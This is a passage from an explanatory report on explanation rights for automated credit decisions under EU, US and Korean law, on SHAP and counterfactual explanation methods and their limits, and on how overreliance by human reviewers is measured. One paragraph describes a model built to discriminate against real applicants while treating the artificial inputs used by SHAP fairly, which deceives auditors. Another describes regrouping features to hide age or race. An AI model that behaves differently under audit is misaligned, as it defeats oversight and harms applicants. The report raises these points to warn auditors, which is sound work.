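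However, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm this. If the bank's system doesn't legally count as high-risk until December 2027, the applicant can't use Article 86 before then.

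Article 111(2) is a second obstacle to requiring an explanation from the bank, even if the postponement of Article 6(2) makes no difference because Annex III already lists credit scoring. For older systems whose design stays the same, it exempts operators, including deployers such as the bank, from almost the whole Act and not only from the postponed rules. Every system that banks use today counts as older because it was on the market before December 2027. Taken literally, Article 111(2) would mean that the bank owes no explanation under Article 86 yet, and might never owe one if the system stays unchanged.

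The wording therefore seems to favour the later date, but the question remains open, because a right that people can use against the deployer could arguably start before the technical requirements for providers apply. Even if it did, the duty to tell people about the system would not start until December 2027, because Article 26(11) is in the postponed part. For consumer lenders, the practical difference may be small, since applicants can already ask for an explanation under the credit rules.

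### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so US applicants avoid the European dispute over the word "solely".

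Regulation B does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of employment" can be enough, even if it doesn't tell her how long she would have needed to stay in her job.

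The commentary also describes ways to select reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose those people averaged +15 for time in their current job, +25 for income and −15 for missed payments. The loan applicant has +10, +28 and −30. She is 15 points worse on missed payments and 5 points worse on time in her job, but 3 points better on income. The lender would list missed payments first and leave out income.

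The European counterfactual, "you would have needed to earn €1,200 more", concerns her income, the one factor on which she did better than those people. Both answers are true, but only the American one points her towards the error in her file.

US law also gives her a way to find that error. If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

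In circulars in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how these duties apply to AI. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also said that a lender may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if that wasn't the actual reason. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

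### South Korea's more cautious wording

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, AI used in loan screening may count as "high-impact". Affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result. Operators of high-impact systems must also prepare to explain the result and the main criteria, and to outline the training data.

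These duties apply only as far as an explanation is technically possible, and the duty to affected people is also limited to what is reasonable. A Korean company could therefore argue that its model is too complex to explain, an excuse the Court of Justice rejected under the GDPR. A separate Korean law on credit information gives borrowers the right to ask for an explanation of an automated credit evaluation, submit information in their favour and request a new evaluation.

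### How much should people be told?

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wants companies to explain significant AI decisions without waiting for a request. The explanation should cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the result. A company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons within a short deadline. If an explanation suggests that the company broke the AI Act, the person affected could complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

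BEUC argues that people can't exercise their other rights without this information. It cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. It also expects the GDPR case law to guide how Article 86 of the AI Act is interpreted, because both laws require "meaningful" information.

Some of these demands would help the loan applicant directly. If the refusal letter included an explanation, she could spot the stranger's missed payment even if she didn't know to ask for an explanation. BEUC also hopes explanations could reveal biased data or poor validation. A single applicant is unlikely to find such problems in her own explanation, because detecting unequal treatment usually requires comparing many people. An auditor or authority with access to the bank's records is more likely to find them.

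BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86. The 2026 amendments require guidelines on Article 26, but not on Article 86. The bank therefore can't count on official examples of a good explanation.

Companies worry that explanations will expose their models to competitors. This concern is strongest for exact formulas and weights, which the GDPR does not usually require them to give the applicant, and weaker for the main reasons behind a single refusal. But a competitor could collect explanations from many applicants to reconstruct parts of a model, especially if the explanations include precise thresholds.

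Lenders may also worry that applicants will game the system by improving their scores without becoming more likely to repay. For example, if the bank reveals that the system looks at income in one month, an applicant could ask her employer to move a bonus into that month. Other changes, such as paying bills on time, do make the applicant a better risk. A lender therefore has better grounds for withholding details that are easy to manipulate than for hiding that payment history matters.

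The AI Act partly reflects this difference by leaving AI systems used to detect financial fraud off its list of high-risk credit systems. Article 86 therefore doesn't require a bank to explain to a suspected fraudster how its fraud detection system identified him. The bank has no comparable reason to keep information from the loan applicant, because telling her about a missed payment that was never hers lets her get it removed without helping her manipulate the system.

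## What can explanation methods reliably say about a decision?

If the supplier's system is too complex to interpret directly, the bank needs separate software to explain a low score. Even when this software calculates correctly, it can give the bank, the officer and the applicant a wrong idea of how the system behaves.

### How SHAP works

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output in one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the method from a game theory formula for sharing a group's earnings among its members.

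Suppose a lender considers only two yes/no inputs, income and savings. Half of applicants have an income, half have savings, and the two are independent. The lender grants a loan only to people who have both. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average output is 1/4. An applicant with an income but no savings gets 0, so SHAP divides the difference from the average, −1/4, between the two inputs.

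SHAP reveals her inputs one at a time and records how the expected output changes. If her income comes first, the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because half of the people with an income also have savings. Her lack of savings then lowers it to 0. If savings come first, the expected output falls to 0, and her income makes no further difference. SHAP then averages each input's effect over the two orders.

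| Order | Change from income | Change from savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Savings, then income | 0 | −1/4 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+1/8** | **−3/8** |

The two values sum to −1/4, as they should. For a model with d inputs, the SHAP value of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other people. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs, the sum for each one covers more than 500,000 sets, so software often estimates it from a sample.

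The lender would refuse the applicant with or without her income, so it would be a mistake to read the +1/8 for income as meaning that she would be worse off without it. If she had no income, her output would still be 0, but her SHAP values would change to −1/8 for income and −1/8 for savings. The value for savings would change even though her savings had not, because the inputs interact, and savings matter only to people who have an income. With her income, obtaining savings would raise her output from 0 to 1, so the original −3/8 for savings doesn't measure how much they would help her.

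SHAP values are easier to use when a model adds up separate contributions, as the points rule does. If the comparison group is the people at or just above the threshold, the SHAP values for the applicant with 608 points are the same differences that a US lender could use to pick its reasons: −5 for time in her job, +3 for income and −15 for missed payments. If the bank removed the missed payment, the value for missed payments would go from −15 to +15, and her score would rise by the same 30 points.

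### What a counterfactual leaves out

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR. For the applicant with an income but no savings, the counterfactual is "if you had had savings, you would have got the loan". This is true, and she can learn from it what to do, which she can't from the SHAP values.

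But the explanation leaves out her income, which she also needs to get the loan. If she loses her job while she is saving, the lender will refuse her again. She can't even tell from the explanation that the lender considers income, because a lender that gave loans to everyone with savings could give her the same explanation.

### One refusal, several explanations

The main reason for refusing credit can depend on which group the applicant is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses simulated credit records to examine an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her payment problems were the main reason for her low score when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Her heavy use of credit was the main reason when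 she was compared with people who had passed despite payment histories closer to hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average. Both explanations are correct, but a bank that chose the comparison group case by case could give whichever reason it preferred.

An explanation can also depend on how software represents an input. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped people's ages into ranges before computing SHAP values, without changing the model. For one person in US census data, age fell from the most important input to the fifth most important.

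Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar test but also measured how much SHAP values vary when the software is rerun. He trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then grouped ages in six different ways and explained the same 120 predictions each time. Depending on the grouping, 45–94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a large change in the SHAP value for age, meaning one bigger than 95% of the changes from rerunning the software. The order of importance barely changed, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. These results suggest that a letter listing the main reasons would be more reliable than one giving exact numbers. Hwang and colleagues found bigger changes in rank with other data and another type of model, so a bank would have to check its own system.

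Patel also showed that, for the version of SHAP he used, grouping ages is equivalent to explaining the original model's output for a slightly different person. If everyone aged 30 to 40 counts as 35, a 31-year-old gets an explanation for someone aged 35. This fits poorly with the GDPR requirement to explain the procedure actually applied to the person's own data.

Retraining can change explanations too. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same Taiwanese credit card data, varying only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The models predicted defaults about equally well. Some inputs kept the same rank in overall SHAP importance across the models and others didn't, depending on how important the input was. This isn't necessarily a flaw in SHAP, since equally accurate models can work differently. But the main reasons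 in the bank's refusal letters could change after an update that leaves accuracy unchanged.

The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. In a fraud detection test, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 30 samples of the data, using a measure on which 1 means identical rankings. A model made of decision trees scored 0.99, but two neural networks scored only about 0.5.

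### When methods disagree

SHAP and LIME are both popular feature attribution methods. LIME slightly varies a person's inputs, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and none described a principled way to resolve them.

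*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the methods often compute different quantities, so many of these disagreements do not mean that one method is wrong. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, a credit file contains two entries for the same missed payment. A method that measures what each entry adds once everything else is known gives both zero, because either one makes the other redundant. SHAP averages what each entry adds over every order in which the inputs could be introduced, so it splits the effect equally between them. Before treating a disagreement as an error, a bank should therefore check that both methods explain the same output, treat the inputs in the same way and use the same comparison group.

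### Explanations that hide discrimination

A dishonest lender can exploit this flexibility. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender that wrongly rejects a young applicant, finds that age has a high SHAP value and fears a lawsuit. The lender groups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", which makes the applicant's age look ordinary and shrinks its SHAP value. The researchers also wrote software that searches for the age ranges that best hide age's importance while barely affecting the model's predictions. In other tests, merging two racial categories reduced the apparent importance of race to almost zero.

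Slack and colleagues described an earlier attack that uses a deceptive model. To compute SHAP values, software often combines one person's data with other people's, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A supplier could build a system that discriminates against real applicants but treats the artificial ones fairly, so that the SHAP values look harmless. An auditor who saw only the explanations could miss the discrimination, but could find it by comparing the system's outputs for real applicants.

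### What can an explanation rule out?

Even an honest and exact explanation may reveal little about how a model treats other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models a person considers possible and keep those that would give her the output she received. They then discard any that do not fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if discarding these models narrows down how the model could treat other people.

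In the two-input example, suppose the applicant knows that the lender considers only income and savings, and knows how common each is. From being refused, she learns that the lender refuses people with an income but no savings. It might accept or refuse each of the three other combinations, so eight rules are possible. From the counterfactual, she learns that people with both get a loan, which leaves four rules. The SHAP values of +1/8 and −3/8 fit only the true rule, so they are very informative for a model this simple, although hardly any applicant would do the algebra.

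Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values can be uninformative for complex models. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, one applicant's SHAP values rule out nothing about how it treats any finite sample of other applicants. A tree with enough branches could give those applicants any outputs and use its remaining branches to produce the same SHAP values. SHAP values become informative again when the depth is limited, because a tree with K levels of questions can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs.

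They prove much the same for ordinary counterfactuals, which describe just one case with a different outcome. The exception is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that would alter the outcome, since this implies that the model refuses everyone who differs less from the applicant. But the search software people use in practice does not guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

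These results concern what a person can rule out with certainty. A complex model might still usually behave as its explanations suggest, but the researchers leave the question of what is probable to future work. They also accept that explanations can help people explore data and find bugs. A loan officer can likewise use an explanation to decide what to check in a file, without drawing any conclusion about other applicants. The applicant has a harder problem, because she wants to know what the system will do when she reapplies with different data.

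### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the missing information in an Explanation Card, which describes how far an explanation holds and which conclusions the reader can draw from it. The organisation that provides the explanation has to work this out instead of the reader.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She would then be relying on the first two of these conditions, and perhaps also on the third:

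- **Monotonicity:** having more than $14,000, or a higher income, would not lead to another refusal.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice still works if her other data change somewhat, for example because she is two years older.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change would also work for similar applicants.

A complex model may violate all three. The paper proves that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative, while monotonicity alone is not enough.

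A sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (DM). The advice remains valid as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account, though few people would guess that opening one could lose them a loan. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of her dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

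They could read these limits directly from the branches of the tree. A bank whose system combines hundreds of trees would need another way to find the region of validity, which could be tiny. If so, the card would at least warn the applicant not to rely on the advice.

Their card for SHAP is more technical. It is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The card plots the SHAP values for age among the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. These values can rise with age even though the model would predict a lower risk for this patient if she were older, because changing her age also changes the SHAP values of her other inputs. The card therefore adds two dotted lines, which show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age.

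The researchers also derive a bound on the error from treating the model as a sum of separate contributions. Suppose that, within a group of similar cases, an input's SHAP value varies among cases with the same value for that input, with an average variance of at most ε. If this holds for all d inputs, a purely additive model can match the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With 10 inputs and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1. If the output is a probability of default, this could be the difference between 15% and 25%.

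The cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and give deployers material for the explanations they must give under Article 86. But the researchers leave user studies to future work, so it is still unknown whether applicants and doctors who read a card draw fewer wrong conclusions.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. With the points rule, the bank needs no separate software that might misdescribe the system, and it can work out from the rule which changes would get the applicant a loan. But an interpretable model can still rely on wrong data, such as a stranger's missed payment, and the bank still has to choose a comparison group when it picks the main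 reasons for a refusal.

The main objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Researchers often measure predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC on Taiwanese credit card data of about 0.72 for logistic regression, the traditional method behind credit scorecards, and about 0.78 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Out of 1,000 such pairs of borrowers, XGBoost would rank almost 60 more correctly. The paper also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which methods that combine many models gained 0.03–0.05 in AUC.

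Other readable models have come much closer to the opaque ones in accuracy. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, held a competition using data on home equity loans. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a model with two rules of three conditions each was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. On the same data, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.8% for a model that adds up contributions in two layers, the best result among the models the paper compared.

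Newer methods let each input's contribution follow a curve instead of a straight line. The best known, the explainable boosting machine, can also include interactions between pairs of inputs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which it performed about as well as XGBoost. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a way to build scorecards that people can add up by hand, often with little loss of accuracy.

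In these studies, the largest losses come from plain logistic regression and the smallest from newer readable models. But the studies used different data, so the gap may partly reflect how complicated the patterns in each dataset were. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 where the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in predicting default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

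A lender therefore can't learn from the literature alone how much predictive accuracy it would lose by using a simple model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves the predictions. A lender that buys its system could ask the supplier for this comparison before signing the contract.

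A lender can also combine a readable score with an opaque correction, as Kanziga and colleagues did. On data from Taiwan, their hybrid matched XGBoost, but the correction counted for much more in some cases than in others. They also used the hybrid to predict who had a bank account in East African survey data. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to be in the group where the correction mattered most, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. If the same pattern held in lending, the lender would find it hardest to explain its decisions to rural and less-educated applicants.

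## How is overreliance measured?

An explanation may or may not help the loan officer catch a wrong score, depending on how he reacts to the explanation. Researchers study such reactions in experiments where they know which AI outputs are wrong.

### The standard experiment

In the usual design, participants judge a case alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The researchers randomly assign some of them to see an explanation as well, and make sure some of the advice is wrong.

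Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with hotel reviews, half of them fakes written by paid online workers. Each of 200 people recruited online classified 16 reviews as genuine or fake. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

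Researchers need the first answer to distinguish a person who followed the AI from one who would have reached the same verdict alone. But answering first may make participants think harder than the loan officer does at work, where he sees the score at the top of the file before he has formed a view. Some researchers therefore show the advice from the start and compare the results with those of a separate group that works without AI.

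### Acceptance rates

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong AI advice that people accept. Researchers also need to measure the share of right advice that people accept, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would look like a perfect reviewer.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 yes/no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. These invented results compare reviewers who see only the output with reviewers who also see an explanation:

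| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct final decisions | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

In a yes/no case, rejecting a wrong output means giving the right answer. The reviewers with explanations make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions, compared with 60 + 10 = 70 without. But they also accept 14 wrong outputs instead of 10, so overreliance rises from 50% to 70%. A bank that looked only at accuracy would miss this increase and conclude that the explanations had worked.

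In this example, explanations prevent 12 underreliance mistakes but cause 4 overreliance mistakes. If accepting a wrong output costs the bank more than three times as much as rejecting a right one, explanations leave it worse off despite the higher accuracy. The AI alone would also have been right 80 times, so neither group does better than it would by accepting every output.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

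### Better judgement or more acceptance?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), success depends partly on whether overseers can detect the relevant cues. In the loan case, one cue might be an unfamiliar address on the record of the missed payment.

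Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the theory to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) from their general tendency to accept advice (c). If H is the acceptance rate for right advice and F the rate for wrong advice, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, 75% becomes 0.67 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

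| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.67 − 0 = 0.67 | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 |
| c | −½ × (0.67 + 0) = −0.34 | −½ × (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90 |

The explanations barely improved the reviewers' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (d′), but made them much more willing to accept any output (c). If d′ had stayed at 0.67 and only c had changed, accuracy would still have risen to about 77%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from reviewers accepting more outputs from an AI that is usually right.

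These formulas assume that the reviewers' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. They also can't be used directly if a reviewer accepts all or none of the wrong outputs, because z is then infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. Some researchers count catching a wrong output as the "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. With only 20 wrong outputs, a difference between 10 and 14 could be due to chance, so a real study would need far more data.

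### Did the AI change the reviewer's mind?

An acceptance rate for wrong advice includes cases where the reviewer had already made the same mistake alone. To separate these, suppose the invented reviewers had given a first answer to each case before seeing the AI's output:

| First answer | AI output | Cases | Output accepted without explanations | Output accepted with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
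| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 10 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the two middle rows, where the person and the AI disagree. They define two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's right answer, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
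- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which people keep their own right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Explanations raise RAIR from 10/30 (33%) to 22/30 (73%) and lower RSR from 10/12 (83%) to 6/12 (50%), so reporting only one of these ratios would be misleading. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in a real experiment. Explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than feature-based explanations alone, but to lower RSR than no explanation.

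These ratios leave out the eight cases where both the reviewer and the AI were wrong. That makes sense for measuring the AI's influence, but not for judging oversight. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is harmed even if the officer would have made the same mistake without the AI. An explanation that led the officer to notice the mistake would have helped her.

Researchers also calculate "overreliance" as different fractions. With explanations, the invented reviewers accept 14 of 20 wrong outputs (70%). They abandon a right answer in 6 of the 12 cases where they could have done so (50%). Raees and Papangelis would instead divide these 6 cases by all 42 disagreements, which gives 14%. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which cases each one counted.

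The choice can even reverse the sign of c. Berger and colleagues calculate d′ and c only from disagreements. By that method, the reviewers without explanations have a c of 0.70 instead of −0.34, so they seem to lean towards their own answers. Their d′ changes little, from 0.54 to 0.62. These reviewers are plausible. Across ten real datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answers 80% of the time.

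When the answer is a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far people move towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the AI says 30% and he settles on 15%. He has moved 5 of the 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if he had ignored the AI and 1 if he had adopted its estimate. This measures influence but not whether the influence was good, since he would get the same value for moving towards a wrong estimate. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would mean dividing by zero whenever somebody ignores the advice.)

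### Separating two kinds of loss

A reviewer can make a sensible decision to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of applicants with a certain kind of file, while the reviewer is right about 60%. If the reviewer has no other information, he should follow the AI, even though it will be wrong in one case out of five. Measuring overreliance by how often reviewers accept wrong advice counts all of those cases as overreliance.

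*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. People overrely if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and underrely if it is lower.

The framework's baseline is the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher. In the invented example, the AI alone gets 80 cases right and the reviewers' first answers are right in 62, so the baseline is 80. The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers in each case. It can't exceed 92 here, because both answers are wrong in 8 cases.

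Guo and colleagues then ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they relied on the AI as often as the real reviewers. Without explanations, the reviewers follow the AI in 12 of 42 disagreements. If the AI had been right in all 12, they would have scored 50 + 12 + 12 = 74. With explanations, they follow it in 28 disagreements, so the best possible score is 50 + 28 + 12 = 90.

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Without explanations | With explanations |
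|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 92 | 92 |
| Highest score at the same reliance level | 74 | 90 |
| Actual score | 70 | 78 |
| **Loss from relying too much or too little** | **18** | **2** |
| **Loss from following the AI in the wrong cases** | **4** | **12** |

Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 12 points, so that different tasks can be compared. Without explanations, the reviewers' main error is following the AI too rarely. With explanations, they follow it almost as often as they should, but in 6 of the 28 cases where they do, their own answer was right. The discrimination loss grows although d′ barely changes, because reviewers who switch more often also switch more often when they shouldn't.

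By this definition, the reviewers with explanations still slightly underrely on the AI, even though they accept 70% of its wrong outputs. They follow the AI in 28 of the 42 disagreements, whereas it is right in 30. If nothing in the files revealed which answer was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 42.

However, the benchmark is hard to estimate. A score of 92 is an upper bound, possible only if the files contain enough information to identify the right answer every time. Guo and colleagues calculate this kind of upper bound for real experiments, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. A bank would also need the officers' own first answers, which it does not have if they see the AI's score from the start.

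The right remedy depends on whether people follow the AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which explanations failed to improve results, and they suspected that overreliance was the reason. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this worsened their results only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions worsened them much more. Reducing participants' trust in general would not have solved that problem, so Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

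They also point out that their ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because it contains no information beyond the case data and the AI's output. An explanation can only help real people use that information better, for example by drawing the officer's attention to one line in a long file.

### How reviewers reach a decision

Two officers can accept the same wrong score for different reasons. One may never have opened the file, while the other may have checked the payment record without noticing that it belonged to somebody else. Researchers use several methods to study what happens before the decision.

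**Response times** are the easiest measure to collect, because the software can record them automatically. Very short times suggest that an officer didn't read the file, which is also why courts might examine time stamps. Long times are harder to interpret, since the officer may have been checking carefully, struggling to understand the explanation or dealing with an interruption.

**Eye tracking** uses a camera to record where people look. It can show whether the officer looked at the record or only at the score and the explanation. But he may look at the entry for the missed payment without wondering whose it is.

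Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that logged actions in computer-based tests have proved informative but need their own validation. Before a bank treats long viewing times as a sign of careful review, it should check that officers who take longer catch more wrong scores.

**Thinking aloud** means that participants say what they are thinking as they work. An officer might say, "One missed payment, fair enough," which would show that he never questioned the record. The method is slow, so samples tend to be small, and speaking may change how people think. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) used it with four people to explore a new interface for writing with AI. Such a small study can suggest why people accept advice, but it can't show how often each reason occurs.

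**Confidence ratings** can show whether people recognise their own mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the advice. If explanations make officers equally confident about right and wrong scores, their confidence can't help the bank decide which files need a second look.

**Prediction tests** measure whether people understand the system. Researchers show them a new case and ask them to predict the AI's output, or how that output would change if one input were different. For example, an officer who understands the points rule can work out that the applicant would have passed with an income of €4,000. But he could predict every score correctly and still miss the error in her file, because the system applies its rule to the stranger's missed payment as he expects.

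### What trust questionnaires miss

Questionnaires are much easier to use than any of these methods, but they can miss changes in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, yet RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, which means that participants with explanations adopted correct advice more often.

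People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are only a limited guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

In a trust questionnaire, people usually rate the AI system as a whole, whereas a reviewer has to decide case by case whether to rely on it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, two officers might both reasonably rate its reliability six out of seven, even if one catches most of its mistakes and the other catches none.

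Questionnaires about skill have a similar weakness. Peh and colleagues point out that self-reports measure what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. They cite a review in which only 3 of 16 AI literacy scales tested performance. A training course on automation bias could therefore produce excellent questionnaire results without improving the officers' decisions.

### What studies actually measure

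For their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used a procedure in which participants answered more than once. The most common measures were:

| Measure | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
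| How often people agreed with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switched to its answer | 8 |

Only one study used the weight of advice. Five reported overreliance but not underreliance, which makes it hard to judge whether a new design helped people recognise errors or just made them more suspicious. The last two measures in the table don't show whether following the AI was right. Because the review excluded studies without suitable behavioural measures, it can't show how many researchers rely on questionnaires alone.

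Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use. Ten studies counted any acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance, while ten used Schemmer and colleagues' stricter approach. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed each decision, including cases where the AI only confirmed what the person already thought.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople, mostly recruited online. Seven studies used simulated AI advice instead of a real system. Two used loan data, but both recruited online workers, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to experienced loan officers. Most studies measured reliance in one-off interactions, whereas a loan officer may use the same system for years and learn where it tends to fail.

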